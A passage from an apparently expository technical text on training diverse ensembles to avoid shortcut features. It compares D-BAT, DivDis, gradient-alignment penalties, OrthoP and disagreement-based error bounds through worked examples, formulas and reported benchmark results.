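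| Colour | Shape | First model | Second model | What fixes the second model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Source labels |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Source labels |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Penalty |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Penalty |

Consider an object with colour 1 and shape 0. The first model always predicts 1, so independent draws differ exactly when the second model draws 0. For colour 0 and shape 1, they differ when the second model draws 1. Writing $P_2(y\mid c,s)$ for the second model's probability of label $y$ given colour $c$ and shape $s$, the average penalty is

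$$\tfrac12\big[-\log P_2(0\mid 1,0)-\log P_2(1\mid 0,1)\big].$$

Both terms reach zero only when the two probabilities equal 1. Together with the source labels, this makes the second model's prediction equal to the shape on all four inputs.

The sum covers only the two conflict inputs, so the proof uses a conflict share of 100%. The theorem, however, defines the unlabeled distribution as uniform over all combinations of colour, shape and label that are absent from the source data. Read literally, this includes objects whose colour and shape are both 1 but whose label is 0, which the proof leaves out. Without their labels, these objects are identical to source inputs, so the second model must agree with the first on them. Including them would make the penalty infinite for every permitted model.

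In practice, the unlabeled set must therefore contain the competing features in combinations that the source data lack. The result also depends on having only two features. Suppose a third feature, texture, matches the label in the source data, and the unlabeled set contains the six other combinations of colour, shape and texture equally often. To contradict the colour rule on all six, the second model must predict 1 exactly when shape + texture − colour is at least 1. This rule fits the source data but still uses colour, with the opposite sign. It matches the shape rule on four of the six combinations. A model can therefore disagree completely with a colour rule on the unlabeled set and still use colour.

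### Results from 2022

Pagliardini and colleagues tested two-member ensembles on six datasets and reported results for the member with the higher validation accuracy. In coloured MNIST, each digit has its own colour in the source data and a random colour at test time. The two dominoes datasets pair digits with clothes or vehicles. Office-Home contains images of 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles. The researchers trained the models on its product photographs and clip art and tested them on its ordinary photographs.

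The researchers ran the experiments with two kinds of unlabeled set, one from the test distribution and one from elsewhere. The second kind consisted of digits 5 to 9 for coloured MNIST, dominoes made with other kinds of clothing or other CIFAR-10 classes such as frogs and cats, and artworks for Office-Home. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for a single model.

| Dataset | Unlabeled images | Ordinary training | D-BAT |
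|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Test distribution | 12.3 ± 0.7 | 90.2 ± 3.7 |
| Coloured MNIST, digits 0 to 4 | Other digits | 27.1 ± 2.8 | 90.1 ± 1.9 |
| Digits and clothes | Test distribution | 52.9 ± 0.1 | 94.8 ± 0.3 |
| Digits and clothes | Other clothes | 52.9 ± 0.1 | 89.0 ± 0.6 |
| Digits and vehicles | Test distribution | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 73.3 ± 1.2 |
| Digits and vehicles | Other classes | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 58.0 ± 0.6 |
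| Waterbirds | Test distribution | 86.0 ± 0.5 | 88.7 ± 0.2 |
| Office-Home | Test distribution | 50.4 ± 1.0 | 51.1 ± 0.7 |
| Office-Home | Artworks | 51.7 ± 0.6 | 51.7 ± 0.3 |

The sixth dataset, Camelyon17, also showed a large gain.

The results on coloured digits and dominoes show that D-BAT can find a second feature even when it is completely correlated with the first in the training data. When the unlabelled dominoes came from the test distribution, only half were conflict inputs, so the method worked under weaker conditions than the proof assumes. However, the validation images also combined the features at random, so choosing the better ensemble member relied on labelled conflict inputs.

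D-BAT helped much less with the harder feature when the unlabeled images showed unfamiliar objects. With frogs and cats in place of vehicles, accuracy on the vehicle task rose only from 50.0% to 58.0%, probably because the second model can tell animals from vehicles. It can then follow the digit rule on vehicle images and reverse it on animal images, without learning to tell cars from trucks. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that D-BAT fails when recognising the unlabeled set is easier than learning another feature. This problem did not appear with the coloured digits, perhaps because digits 5 to 9 are closer in shape to the training digits than frogs and cats are to vehicles.

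On Office-Home, the differences for single models were within the reported variation. Averaging the two members helped slightly. With artworks as the unlabeled set, the average scored 54.5%, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary pair. This dataset has no planted shortcut, so it may have no neglected feature of comparable value.

D-BAT can also make an averaged ensemble less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four models on five CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five classes as the unlabeled set, and tested confidence on images from CIFAR-100. Most of the D-BAT ensembles' top probabilities were below 0.7, while many from ordinary ensembles exceeded 0.9. Accuracy on the five training classes was 91.2% for D-BAT and 92% for ordinary ensembles. D-BAT had an advantage in the confidence test because its unlabeled images were small photographs of other objects,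 similar to those in CIFAR-100.

### Disagreement as a bound on error

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a similar objective to estimate how badly an existing classifier might perform on new data. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the existing one on source inputs and disagree with it on new inputs. The disagreement discrepancy is

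$$\Delta(f,g)=D_{\text{new}}(f,g)-D_{\text{source}}(f,g),$$

where $D_{\text{new}}$ and $D_{\text{source}}$ are the fractions of inputs on which $f$ and $g$ differ. If $g$ is the true labelling, Δ is exactly how much the error of $f$ rises from the source data to the new data. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labelling. Their reason is that training chooses the critic to contradict the classifier, while nobody chooses the true labels for that purpose. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new data is then at most

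$$\text{source error}+\hat\Delta+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2n_Sn_T}},$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the critic's measured discrepancy and $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of source and new inputs. For δ = 0.01, the square root adds 3.4 percentage points with 10,000 inputs of each kind, and more than 18 points with only 68 new inputs, the size of the smallest test sets in the study.

The critic is a linear function of the existing network's features or output scores. Without this restriction, the bound would rise to 100% whenever the two distributions have no inputs in common. In tests on 11 image datasets, the bound based on output scores was valid in 98.9% of cases, with an average gap of 15.0 percentage points from the true error. Four competing estimators were closer on average, with gaps of 6.7 to 10.6 points, but they underestimated the error in 70% to 88% of cases. These figures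 exclude classifiers trained to make source and new inputs indistinguishable in their features. The bound was valid for only 75% of those cases, because similar features limit how much a critic can disagree.

Complete correlation can cause the same failure. Suppose a network's features record only the background, and grass and sand are equally common in both distributions. Any critic built on these features disagrees with the network equally often on source and new inputs, so the discrepancy is zero. The bound then predicts no rise in error, even if half of the new photographs are conflict inputs. A D-BAT member trains its own features, so it can learn to detect the animal.

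### A convex disagreement loss

Rosenfeld and Garg criticise the losses that earlier methods used to produce disagreement. In 2020, Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka proposed the negative of the usual cross-entropy loss. This loss has no lower bound, so the critic can reduce the total by making a few disagreements more extreme while still agreeing on most inputs.

Their objection to D-BAT's loss is more limited. When the first model is certain of class *y*, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the second gives to all other classes together. With many classes, this can be small even if *y* remains the second model's top prediction. The loss is also not convex in the network's output scores, so gradient descent has no guarantee of reaching its minimum even for a linear critic. Rosenfeld and Garg propose instead

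$$\ell_{\text{dis}}=\frac{1}{\log 2}\log\Big(1+\exp\big(s_y-\bar s_{\text{other}}\big)\Big),$$

where $s_y$ is the second model's score for class *y* and $\bar s_{\text{other}}$ is its average score for the other classes. This loss is convex, and it is at least 1 whenever *y* is still the top prediction. The table compares the two losses for ten classes.

| Second model's probabilities | Top class is *y*? | D-BAT loss | Rosenfeld and Garg's loss |
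|---|---|---|---|
| 91% for *y*, 1% for each other class | Yes | 2.41 | 6.52 |
| 11% for *y*, about 9.9% for each other class | Yes | 0.12 | 1.08 |
| 91% for one other class, 1% for each remaining class including *y* | No | 0.01 | 0.68 |

The second row shows the weakness in D-BAT's loss, which is low for an almost flat prediction even though the models still agree. The last row shows a disadvantage of the alternative, which stays fairly high after a confident disagreement because it compares *y* with the average score of the other classes, most of which are also unlikely.

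With the same settings and random seeds, critics trained with the new loss reached a larger average discrepancy than those trained with D-BAT's loss. The difference was significant on both training data (p = 0.024) and test data (p = 0.009). Rosenfeld and Garg still call D-BAT's loss "reasonably competitive", and it reached very high discrepancies on some datasets. Negative cross-entropy did much worse than both.

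These comparisons measure how much a critic disagrees, not whether it has learned a useful feature. The criticism also does not apply to two-class tasks, because when the first model is certain, both losses reduce to ordinary training on the opposite label, apart from a constant factor. Most of the D-BAT datasets, including the dominoes, have two classes.

### Inputs common to both distributions

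When an input is common in both the source data and the unlabeled set, the source loss and the penalty conflict. Suppose the unlabeled set in the colour-and-shape example contains all four combinations equally often. On an object whose colour and shape are both 1, the second model minimises the combined objective by giving label 1 a probability of 2/(2 + α). This probability is 95% when α = 0.1 and 67% when α = 1. If α exceeds 2, the second model mislabels an object that appears in its training data.

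In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) identify the same competition in Rosenfeld and Garg's method, where it makes critics disagree more than necessary. They train another classifier to distinguish source inputs from new ones, then weight the disagreement loss on each new input by the estimated probability that it is new. New inputs that look like source data therefore count less. On several image datasets, this produced tighter error bounds that remained reliable. In D-BAT, the same weighting would reduce the pressure to disagree about a cow on grass, but Mishra and Liu tested it only for estimating error.

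The choice of loss also affects the outcome of this competition. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that minimising Rosenfeld and Garg's loss together with cross-entropy can fail to maximise the true discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. To maximise the true discrepancy, a critic should disagree on any input that is more common in the new data than in the source data. A short calculation shows that, with ten classes and without the constant 1/log 2, the combined loss favours disagreement only if the input is at least 1.8 times as common in the new data. With two classes, the threshold is 1, as it should be.

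Marchant and colleagues propose a loss without this flaw. It achieved a larger discrepancy than existing losses in almost 80% of the cases they tested. They note that D-BAT's objective also lacks a proof of consistency. Their experiments cover error bounds and the detection of harmful changes in data, not whether the new loss would produce better ensembles.

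## Penalties on the alignment of input gradients

Unlike DivDis and D-BAT, the method of Teney and colleagues compares members on the source data. It measures how each member's output would change if a training input changed slightly, and penalises pairs of members whose outputs would change in the same way. This penalty needs no unlabeled set, which helps a developer who does not know what inputs the system will receive after training.

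### What an input gradient shows

An input gradient has one entry for each feature the member receives. A large entry means a small change in that feature would change the output a lot. A zero entry means the member ignores the feature, at least near that input.

Suppose each photograph of a cow or camel consists of two numbers, *b* for the background (1 for grass, −1 for sand) and *a* for the animal (1 for a cow, −1 for a camel). The source data contain only (1, 1) and (−1, −1). One ensemble member uses *b* as its score for "cow", and another uses *a*. Their scores are equal on every source photograph, but their input gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles.

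Comparing the members' weights or internal activations would be less informative than comparing their input gradients. Reordering a network's neurons changes its weights and activations but not the function it computes, and the input gradient depends only on that function.

### From different gradients to different predictions

Teney and colleagues justify the penalty with a first-order approximation. Near a training point $x_0$, the output of member *i* is roughly

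$$f_i(x)\approx f_i(x_0)+\nabla f_i(x_0)\cdot(x-x_0).$$

The source loss pushes all members toward the same output at $x_0$. If they reach it, the first term cancels when one member's output is subtracted from another's:

$$f_1(x)-f_2(x)\approx\big[\nabla f_1(x_0)-\nabla f_2(x_0)\big]\cdot(x-x_0).$$

Members with different gradients can therefore agree at the training point and diverge away from it. Moving from a cow on grass, (1, 1), to a cow on sand, (−1, 1), changes the input by (−2, 0). This lowers the background member's score from 1 to −1 and leaves the animal member's score at 1.

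The approximation is exact in this example because both members are linear. In a deep network, it holds only near the training point, and a conflict input may be far away. The formula also implies that the members diverge only if the input moves in a direction in which their gradients differ, a condition that becomes important for images.

### Dot product and squared cosine

For each pair of members, Teney and colleagues add up the dot products of their gradients over the training points:

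$$P(f_i,f_j)=\sum_k \nabla f_i^{\star}(x_k)\cdot\nabla f_j^{\star}(x_k).$$

The star means that each gradient is taken of the member's highest class score. Using the classification loss or the correct class's score instead gave worse results.

An earlier penalty uses the angle between the gradients and ignores their lengths. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, minimise the squared cosine:

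$$\cos^2(\nabla f_i,\nabla f_j)=\frac{(\nabla f_i\cdot\nabla f_j)^2}{\|\nabla f_i\|^2\,\|\nabla f_j\|^2}.$$

These penalties are meant to produce local independence, which means that small random changes to an input affect the two members' outputs independently. To first order, a random change δ alters member *i*'s output by $\nabla f_i\cdot\delta$. If δ is Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, the correlation between the two output changes is the cosine of the angle between the members' gradients. The mutual information between the output changes is $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\cos^2)$ bits. It is zero when the gradients are at right angles, half a bit at 45 degrees, and grows without limit as the gradients become parallel or opposite.

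In *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) derive the same penalty differently. They move an input slightly in the direction that raises one member's output fastest and require the other member's output to stay constant. The second output changes in proportion to the dot product of the two members' gradients, so they penalise the square of that dot product. They then divide by the gradients' lengths because this worked better in practice.

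The two penalties treat some pairs of gradients very differently.

| Member 1's gradient | Member 2's gradient | Dot product | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 0.01 | 1 |

The dot product is lowest when the gradients point in opposite directions. In that case, more grass would raise one member's score for "cow" and lower the other's, although both recognise the cow in the training photograph. The squared cosine treats such members as duplicates, as does the mutual information in DivDis.

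The last row shows that members can also reduce the dot product by making their gradients shorter while still using the same feature. A shorter gradient makes a member less sensitive to all small changes in its input, which can improve accuracy on new data without making the members more diverse.

Teney and colleagues report in an appendix that cosine distances did not improve on the dot product, and neither did measures designed to spread the whole group of gradients evenly. Squaring the gradients before comparing them, which is different from squaring the cosine, failed completely. Taking absolute values of the gradients worked about as well as leaving them unchanged. With absolute values, the dot product cannot be negative, so the method probably does not depend on its reward for opposite gradients.

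The evidence since then is mixed. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) bases its method on the squared cosine, but on the four-block images, 128 members trained with the dot product alone did better than 1,024 trained with the squared cosine alone. Teney et al. also found that the dot product worked better on features from a pretrained network, and say they do not know why.

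### Second derivatives and the cost of each pair

The penalty contains derivatives with respect to the input, so minimizing it by gradient descent requires second derivatives, which show how a change in each weight would alter the input gradient. Computing them takes extra time and memory. In the 2019 experiments by Ross and colleagues, training with the penalty took about 1.5 times as long as training the same networks independently. Linear members avoid the extra work because their input gradient is their weight vector.

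The number of pairs grows quickly, from 28 with eight members to 2,016 with 64, but each pair is cheap. Every member needs only one input gradient per training point, and a further pair adds only a dot product between two gradients that the program has already computed. For the dot-product penalty, the program can even skip the pairs. Writing $g_i$ for member *i*'s gradient at one training point,

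$$\sum_{i\neq j}g_i\cdot g_j=\Big\|\sum_i g_i\Big\|^2-\sum_i\|g_i\|^2.$$

If the lengths are fixed, the right-hand side is lowest when the gradients add up to zero. For three members with gradients of equal length, this happens when the gradients are 120 degrees apart, not at right angles.

Teney and colleagues trained 96 small members in parallel on a laptop's graphics processor. They had first trained members one after another, as D-BAT does, but could not match the results of joint training. On the four-block images, each new member just moved to another pixel of the same digit. Pagliardini and colleagues, however, found joint training unstable with D-BAT. The penalties may explain the difference, because moving to a neighbouring pixel changes a member's gradient but hardly changes its predictions. The move therefore lowers a gradient penalty but leaves D-BAT's penalty almost unchanged.

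### Results on tables of measurements

Gradient penalties are easiest to interpret when the input is a few distinct measurements. A 2018 toy problem from Ross and colleagues had eight input numbers and four rules, each of which used its own pair of inputs and fitted the training data. Ordinary networks, logistic regression and decision trees all learned a mixture of the rules. Four networks trained with the squared cosine penalty each learned something very close to one of the rules.

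Ross and colleagues (2019) tested the method on five public datasets. To create a shift between training and test data, they trained on the half of the examples closest to the centre of the data and tested on the rest. The penalty raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.87 to 0.96 on radar signals and from 0.92 to 0.96 on mushrooms, relative to networks that differed only in their random seeds. On the other three datasets, the area changed by at most 0.01.

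They also predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory results, vital signs and basic patient data. With 1,000 training records, the penalty raised the area under the curve from 0.684 to 0.711. With the full dataset of more than a million records, both kinds of ensemble reached 0.750, and validation selected the weakest penalty tested. The larger sample probably left fewer rules that fitted equally well, so the penalty had less effect.

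Two intensive-care doctors examined the features the members used. High levels of creatinine and urea in the blood are both signs of kidney failure, but ordinary networks associated high urea with death and high creatinine with a slightly lower risk of it. With the penalty, the two members divided these correlated measurements between them, and one member associated high creatinine with death, as expected. This helped the doctors notice that the measurements were partly redundant. However, if both levels rise together in a patient, two members that divide the measurements this way would tend to give the same warning.

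The squared cosine also depends on the features' units. Measuring one feature in smaller units changes the angle between the gradients without changing any prediction, so developers should put all features on a common scale first.

### Activity recognition and PACS

Teney and colleagues tested the dot-product penalty on two image tasks without artificial blocks. One is the activity-recognition dataset with misleading backgrounds, where, for example, people climb rock in the training images and ice in the test images. The members were small networks that received features from a frozen image network. On both tasks, multiplying each gradient entry by the value of its feature before taking the dot product worked clearly better than using the gradients alone.

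They trained 64 members at a time and also tried two penalties that do not compare members. One penalises long input gradients and the other penalises large output scores. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Penalty | Average member | All members combined | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 ± 0.3 | 63.1 ± 0.2 | 64.9 ± 0.7 |
| Long gradients | 63.7 ± 0.4 | 64.5 ± 0.7 | 67.0 ± 0.9 |
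| Large output scores | 64.3 ± 0.2 | 65.2 ± 0.5 | 67.0 ± 0.4 |
| Aligned gradients | 64.4 ± 0.2 | 66.1 ± 0.3 | 67.1 ± 0.3 |

Penalising long gradients or large scores raised the best member's accuracy by 2.1 points, almost as much as the alignment penalty did, so the best member's result is weak evidence that diversity helped. The alignment penalty had a somewhat clearer advantage on the combined prediction, where it beat the next-best penalty by 0.9 points. All of these figures are optimistic, because the researchers used test accuracy to choose the best member and to set the weight of each penalty.

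PACS contains seven kinds of object in four visual styles. The researchers trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, again choosing the best of 64 members by test accuracy.

| Test style | Best member without penalty (%) | Best member with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 85.1 | 86.5 |
| Cartoons | 78.7 | 81.1 |
| Photographs | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Sketches | 71.7 | 72.8 |
| Average | 82.9 | 84.2 |

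The average member improved by almost as much as the best one, from 82.0% to 82.9%. Shorter gradients could again explain such a general improvement, but a test on another image collection, VLCS, separates the two explanations better. Teney and colleagues took the member that scored best on the art images and used it to detect horses and people in VLCS. The area under the ROC curve was 79.7% with the alignment penalty, 74.6% without a penalty and 74.1% with the penalty on long gradients. The alignment penalty evidently produced a member that shorter gradients alone did not, although the comparison covers only two kinds of object.

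### Two pixels with the same value

Orthogonal gradients do not guarantee different predictions. Suppose two pixels always have the same value *t*, so that every real input is (*t*, *t*). If one member outputs the first pixel's value and another outputs the second's, their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The dot product and the squared cosine are both zero, but both members output *t* on every real input.

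The first-order formula explains the failure. The difference between the gradients is (1, −1), and any realistic change moves both pixels by the same amount *s*, so the dot product of (1, −1) and (*s*, *s*) is zero. The members would disagree only on an image in which the two pixels differed, and no such image occurs.

Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so images offer many near-copies of this example. In 2018, Ross and colleagues warned that members could divide an image's alternate pixels between them without learning different rules. They also described a failure involving pixels that never change, such as the black border around a handwritten digit. A member can have an enormous gradient at such a pixel, which determines the direction of the gradient vector. If two members do this with different border pixels, their gradients are almost orthogonal, but their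 predictions on real images stay the same. If the constant pixel is zero, multiplying the gradient by the pixel value prevents this failure.

These failures also occur in practice. When Teney and colleagues used the squared cosine alone on the four-block images, heat maps showed that each member relied on one or a few pixels. No member used a block other than the digit until the ensemble had far more than 32 members.

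### Restricting the comparison to realistic changes

In an appendix to the 2019 paper, Ross and colleagues propose fixing this by projecting each gradient onto the directions in which real data vary and then comparing the projections. The projection removes the parts of a gradient that describe impossible changes. With the duplicated pixels, the only realistic direction is (1, 1). Both gradients project to (½, ½), so the squared cosine rises from 0 to 1 and the penalty correctly treats the members as duplicates.

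When Teney and colleagues tried this in 2022 with members that had hidden layers, training failed. They therefore left the original squared cosine in place and added a second penalty for each member:

$$\big\|\Pi_x\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(x)\big\|^2.$$

Here $\Pi_x$ projects the gradient onto the realistic directions at *x*. The added penalty is zero if the member responds only to realistic changes. A member that reads only the first of the two pixels has the gradient (1, 0) and incurs a penalty of ½. A member that averages the pixels has the gradient (½, ½) and incurs none, but the gradients of two such members have a squared cosine of 1. No pair of members that predict from these pixels can bring both penalties to zero. This is the right result because the data contain only one rule. In experiments by Teney and colleagues, training too many members left some of them with a high source loss.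 They suggest that this could indicate how many rules a dataset supports, but leave the idea for later work.

The program has to learn the realistic directions from examples. Teney and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the straight directions along which the data vary most, and a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct inputs and so can also follow curved patterns. Both need unlabeled inputs, ideally of the kind that the system will receive after training, so the fix loses the original method's advantage of not needing an unlabeled set.

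The repair also makes the content of the unlabeled set important again. Suppose that this set, like the source data, contains only cows on grass and camels on sand. In the two-number version of these photographs, every input is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so the only realistic direction is (1, 1). The formula then treats background and animal as copies of one feature, like the duplicated pixels, and penalises the pair of members that the developer wants. Adding a cow on sand supplies the missing direction. Real photographs are less extreme, because posture and the shade of grass vary even within one class, but conflict inputs still help to show that two features can vary separately. On the four-block images, the repair raised the average of the best scores with eight members from 63.0% to 76.2%. Teney and colleagues had learned the realistic directions there from the training and test images together,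 which covered every combination of blocks.

Even a comparison limited to realistic changes can reward unhelpful diversity. Grass can vary in colour and in texture, so if one member uses the colour and another uses the texture, they may satisfy both penalties even though neither detects the animal.

The penalty can also fail when members share trainable layers. Those layers can copy one feature into two channels, and each member can then use a different copy, just as it could with duplicated pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore advise against training a shared feature extractor with this penalty. They either freeze the extractor or give each member its own network.

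### The repair on tissue images and questions about photographs

On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, Teney and colleagues trained 12 linear classifiers on features from a frozen pretrained network. Projecting the gradients before comparing them worked with these linear classifiers, although it had failed with classifiers that had hidden layers. They repeated the experiment with ten pretrained networks. The table gives the best classifier's accuracy on images from the test hospital for the first network, and its gain over ordinary training for all ten.

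| Training | First network (%) | Average gain over ten networks (points) | Range of gains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.4 | | |
| Squared cosine | 74.6 | 2.6 | −1.5 to 6.2 |
| Squared cosine after PCA projection | 81.6 | 6.0 | 0.1 to 13.2 |
| The same, with fine-tuning and distillation | 82.5 | 6.8 | 0.9 to 15.1 |

In the last row, the researchers fine-tuned each classifier on the features it used most and then trained a single model on the features of the best classifiers. These steps added little. Most of the improvement came from the projection, which more than doubled the average gain from the squared cosine alone.

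The headline result comes from the network with the second-largest gain, so it overstates what a developer should expect. The choice of pretrained network mattered more than the penalty, with accuracy under ordinary training ranging from 60.2% to 78.5% across the ten networks. The penalty also produced some classifiers that were much less accurate than those from ordinary training, so a developer needs labeled images from the new hospital to find the good ones. Fewer than 1,000 may be enough, because accuracy on 1% of the test images had a correlation of 99.87% with accuracy on the rest.

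The results were less consistent on GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. On yes-or-no questions with unusual answers, the best of 16 ordinary members reached 67.3% accuracy. The squared cosine raised this to 69.6%, and adding the penalty on unrealistic directions raised it to 71.5%. But on the full dataset, which is not limited to yes-or-no questions, three members trained with both penalties did not beat three ordinary ones on unusual answers. The best ordinary member reached 35.6%, against 35.2% and 33.8% for two versions of the method. Accuracy on common answers rose by one to three points. Teney and colleagues were still testing whether more members or other penalty weights would help.

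### Removing directions from the input

A related method, OrthoP, prevents reuse of a feature by removing it from the input. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, base it on the observation that a trained network often depends on only a few directions in its input. They prove an extreme case for very wide networks with one hidden layer, under technical conditions on the data and the initial weights. If a threshold on exactly one coordinate can separate the classes, the network relies on that coordinate alone, no matter how many other coordinates also determine the label. They also found that networks trained on Waterbirds depend on only a few directions.

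OrthoP trains one network, removes the main input directions this network uses from the data, and trains the next network on what remains. The second network never receives the removed directions, so its gradient is orthogonal to them. If the first network depends only on those directions, its gradient lies entirely within them, and the two networks' gradients are orthogonal at every input. The method requires neither second derivatives nor a diversity weight.

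Orthogonality by deletion could in principle also fail on duplicated pixels. If the first network used only one of the pixels, the second could still use its copy after that pixel was deleted. This is unlikely with ordinary gradient descent, which changes the weights on equal pixels by equal amounts. A network that starts with small weights will therefore depend mostly on the sum of the two pixels, and removing that direction removes the information in both.

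Morwani and colleagues report that the resulting ensembles are significantly more robust to Gaussian noise. This is an easier test than conflict inputs, because noise makes a grassy background harder to recognise, while a photograph of a cow on sand makes the background rule predict the wrong animal.

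## A problem on which two penalties choose different models

DivDis and D-BAT both compare members' predictions on unlabeled inputs, so the makeup of the unlabeled set can determine which rule a second member learns. Lee and colleagues demonstrated DivDis on a toy problem that illustrates this, in which the inputs are points in a square. Pagliardini and colleagues used almost the same problem to argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity.

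### Three boundaries that fit the same points

In that problem, the source points fill the upper-left quarter (class 0) and the lower-right quarter (class 1). A horizontal line through the centre separates the classes by height, and a vertical line, the correct boundary, separates them by left–right position. The diagonal from the lower-left corner to the upper-right corner uses both coordinates equally. All three lines fit every source label, as does any other line through the centre that crosses the lower-left and upper-right quarters.

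The horizontal and vertical rules agree throughout the two source quarters and disagree throughout the upper-right and lower-left quarters, which contain the conflict inputs. For example, a point in the upper-right quarter is in class 0 by height and class 1 by left–right position. The diagonal rule agrees with the horizontal rule on half of each conflict quarter.

### A member and its exact opposite

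Lee and colleagues considered penalising agreement but rejected the idea because of an extreme case. Suppose one head classifies photographs by their background, and another predicts the opposite on every unlabeled photograph. The heads disagree as much as possible, yet both use only the background. Their mutual information is as high as that of two identical heads, which is why DivDis penalises mutual information and trains heads to make independent predictions rather than opposite ones.

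The source labels weaken this argument. In the square, reversing the horizontal rule gets every source label wrong, so no linear member can both fit the source data and contradict the horizontal rule everywhere. A flexible network can fit the source data and contradict the rule on every unlabeled input if it can distinguish unlabeled inputs from source inputs. This may have happened when D-BAT used dominoes with frogs and cats.

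### The reply from D-BAT

Pagliardini and colleagues replied in an appendix of their paper. They fixed the first model as the horizontal one and drew unlabeled points only from the two conflict quarters. They then rotated a second boundary from horizontal to vertical and measured its disagreement and mutual information with the first, using the DivDis code to compute mutual information. Disagreement was highest for the vertical boundary, which is correct, but mutual information was lowest for the diagonal one. They concluded that mutual information is "theoretically the wrong measure to use".

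The vertical rule scores badly on mutual information because it predicts the opposite of the horizontal rule on every conflict input. The reversed horizontal rule makes the same predictions on those inputs, so no penalty that depends only on those predictions can distinguish it from the vertical rule. The source labels do distinguish them, because only the vertical rule fits those labels.

However, the reply changed the unlabeled set. In the original problem, Lee and colleagues spread the unlabeled points evenly over all four quarters. The vertical and horizontal rules then agree on half of the points, so they are not opposites.

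### Both answers from one formula

Neither group published the following calculation, which shows that each is right about its own unlabeled set. Suppose that two members make fully confident predictions, that each predicts either class half the time, and that they differ on a share *r* of the unlabeled inputs. The joint table then has (1 − *r*)/2 in each agreeing cell and *r*/2 in each disagreeing cell. Putting these values into the formula for mutual information gives

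$$I=1-H(r),\qquad H(r)=-r\log_2 r-(1-r)\log_2(1-r).$$

$H(r)$ is the binary entropy, in bits. It is 0 when *r* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when *r* is ½, so mutual information is lowest when the members differ on exactly half of the inputs. Disagreement is *r*. The table compares possible second models with a fixed horizontal one.

| Unlabeled points | Second model | Disagreement | Mutual information (bits) |
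|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict quarters only | Diagonal | 0.50 | 0 |
| Conflict quarters only | Vertical | 1 | 1 |
| Conflict quarters only | Reversed horizontal | 1 | 1 |
| All four quarters | Diagonal | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| All four quarters | Vertical | 0.50 | 0 |
| All four quarters | Reversed horizontal | 1 | 1 |

With conflict inputs only, mutual information favours the diagonal, as Pagliardini and colleagues found. With all four quarters, it favours the vertical rule, while disagreement favours the reversed horizontal rule. Lee and colleagues warned about this case, in which only the source loss counts against the reversed rule.

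### Conflict shares above and below one half

The same calculation works for an unlabeled set with any conflict share *c*. A second model that fits the source labels can differ from the horizontal model only on conflict inputs, so *r* is at most *c*. A vertical second boundary gives *r* = *c*. Among models that fit the source labels, disagreement therefore favours the vertical rule whenever *c* is above zero.

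Mutual information favours the model whose *r* is closest to ½. If *c* is ½ or less, that is again the vertical rule. If *c* is more than ½, the penalty is lowest when the second model agrees with the horizontal rule on some conflict inputs, so the boundary stops short of vertical. Its angle β above the horizontal satisfies

$$\cot\beta=\frac{2c-1}{c}.$$

Benoit et al. (2023) derived an equivalent formula. The next table gives the angle and accuracy of the resulting model on points spread evenly over the whole square.

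| Conflict share | Angle that minimises mutual information | Accuracy on the whole square |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45° (diagonal) | 75% |
| 75% | 56° | 83% |
| 60% | 72° | 92% |
| 50% or less | 90° (vertical) | 100% |

So far, the calculation has required the second model to fit the source labels, but in training the penalty can outweigh the source loss. Whenever *c* is below 1, D-BAT's penalty pushes the second model toward misclassifying unlabeled inputs that look like source data.

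Mutual information creates a weaker version of the same incentive, and only when *c* is below ½. At a conflict share of 25%, a second member that contradicts the first on all conflict inputs can raise *r* to ½ by also contradicting it on a third of the source-like inputs. To minimise D-BAT's penalty, it would have to contradict the first on all the source-like inputs.

D-BAT's penalty is thus fully compatible with the source labels only when *c* is 1. The correct rule brings the mutual information penalty to zero only when *c* is ½. Between these two values, minimizing mutual information doesn't reach the correct rule, while minimizing D-BAT's penalty conflicts with fitting the source labels.

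The diversity weight α determines how far D-BAT's penalty can override those labels. The probability of 2/(2 + α) in the colour-and-shape example applies to a conflict share of 50%. For other shares, if the source-like unlabeled inputs follow the same distribution as the source data, a flexible second model gives the source label a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha(1-c)}.$$

The second model therefore mislabels source-like inputs when α exceeds 1/(1 − *c*). This threshold rises from 2 at a conflict share of 50% to 10 at 90%. Pagliardini and colleagues used weights from 1 down to one millionth, with the smallest for Camelyon17. They advise a smaller weight when the unlabeled set resembles the source data, because strong disagreement could make the second model mislabel inputs that the first labels correctly. They also found that larger networks needed smaller weights, and suggest that such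 networks can more easily disagree without learning a different feature.

### Training the boundaries

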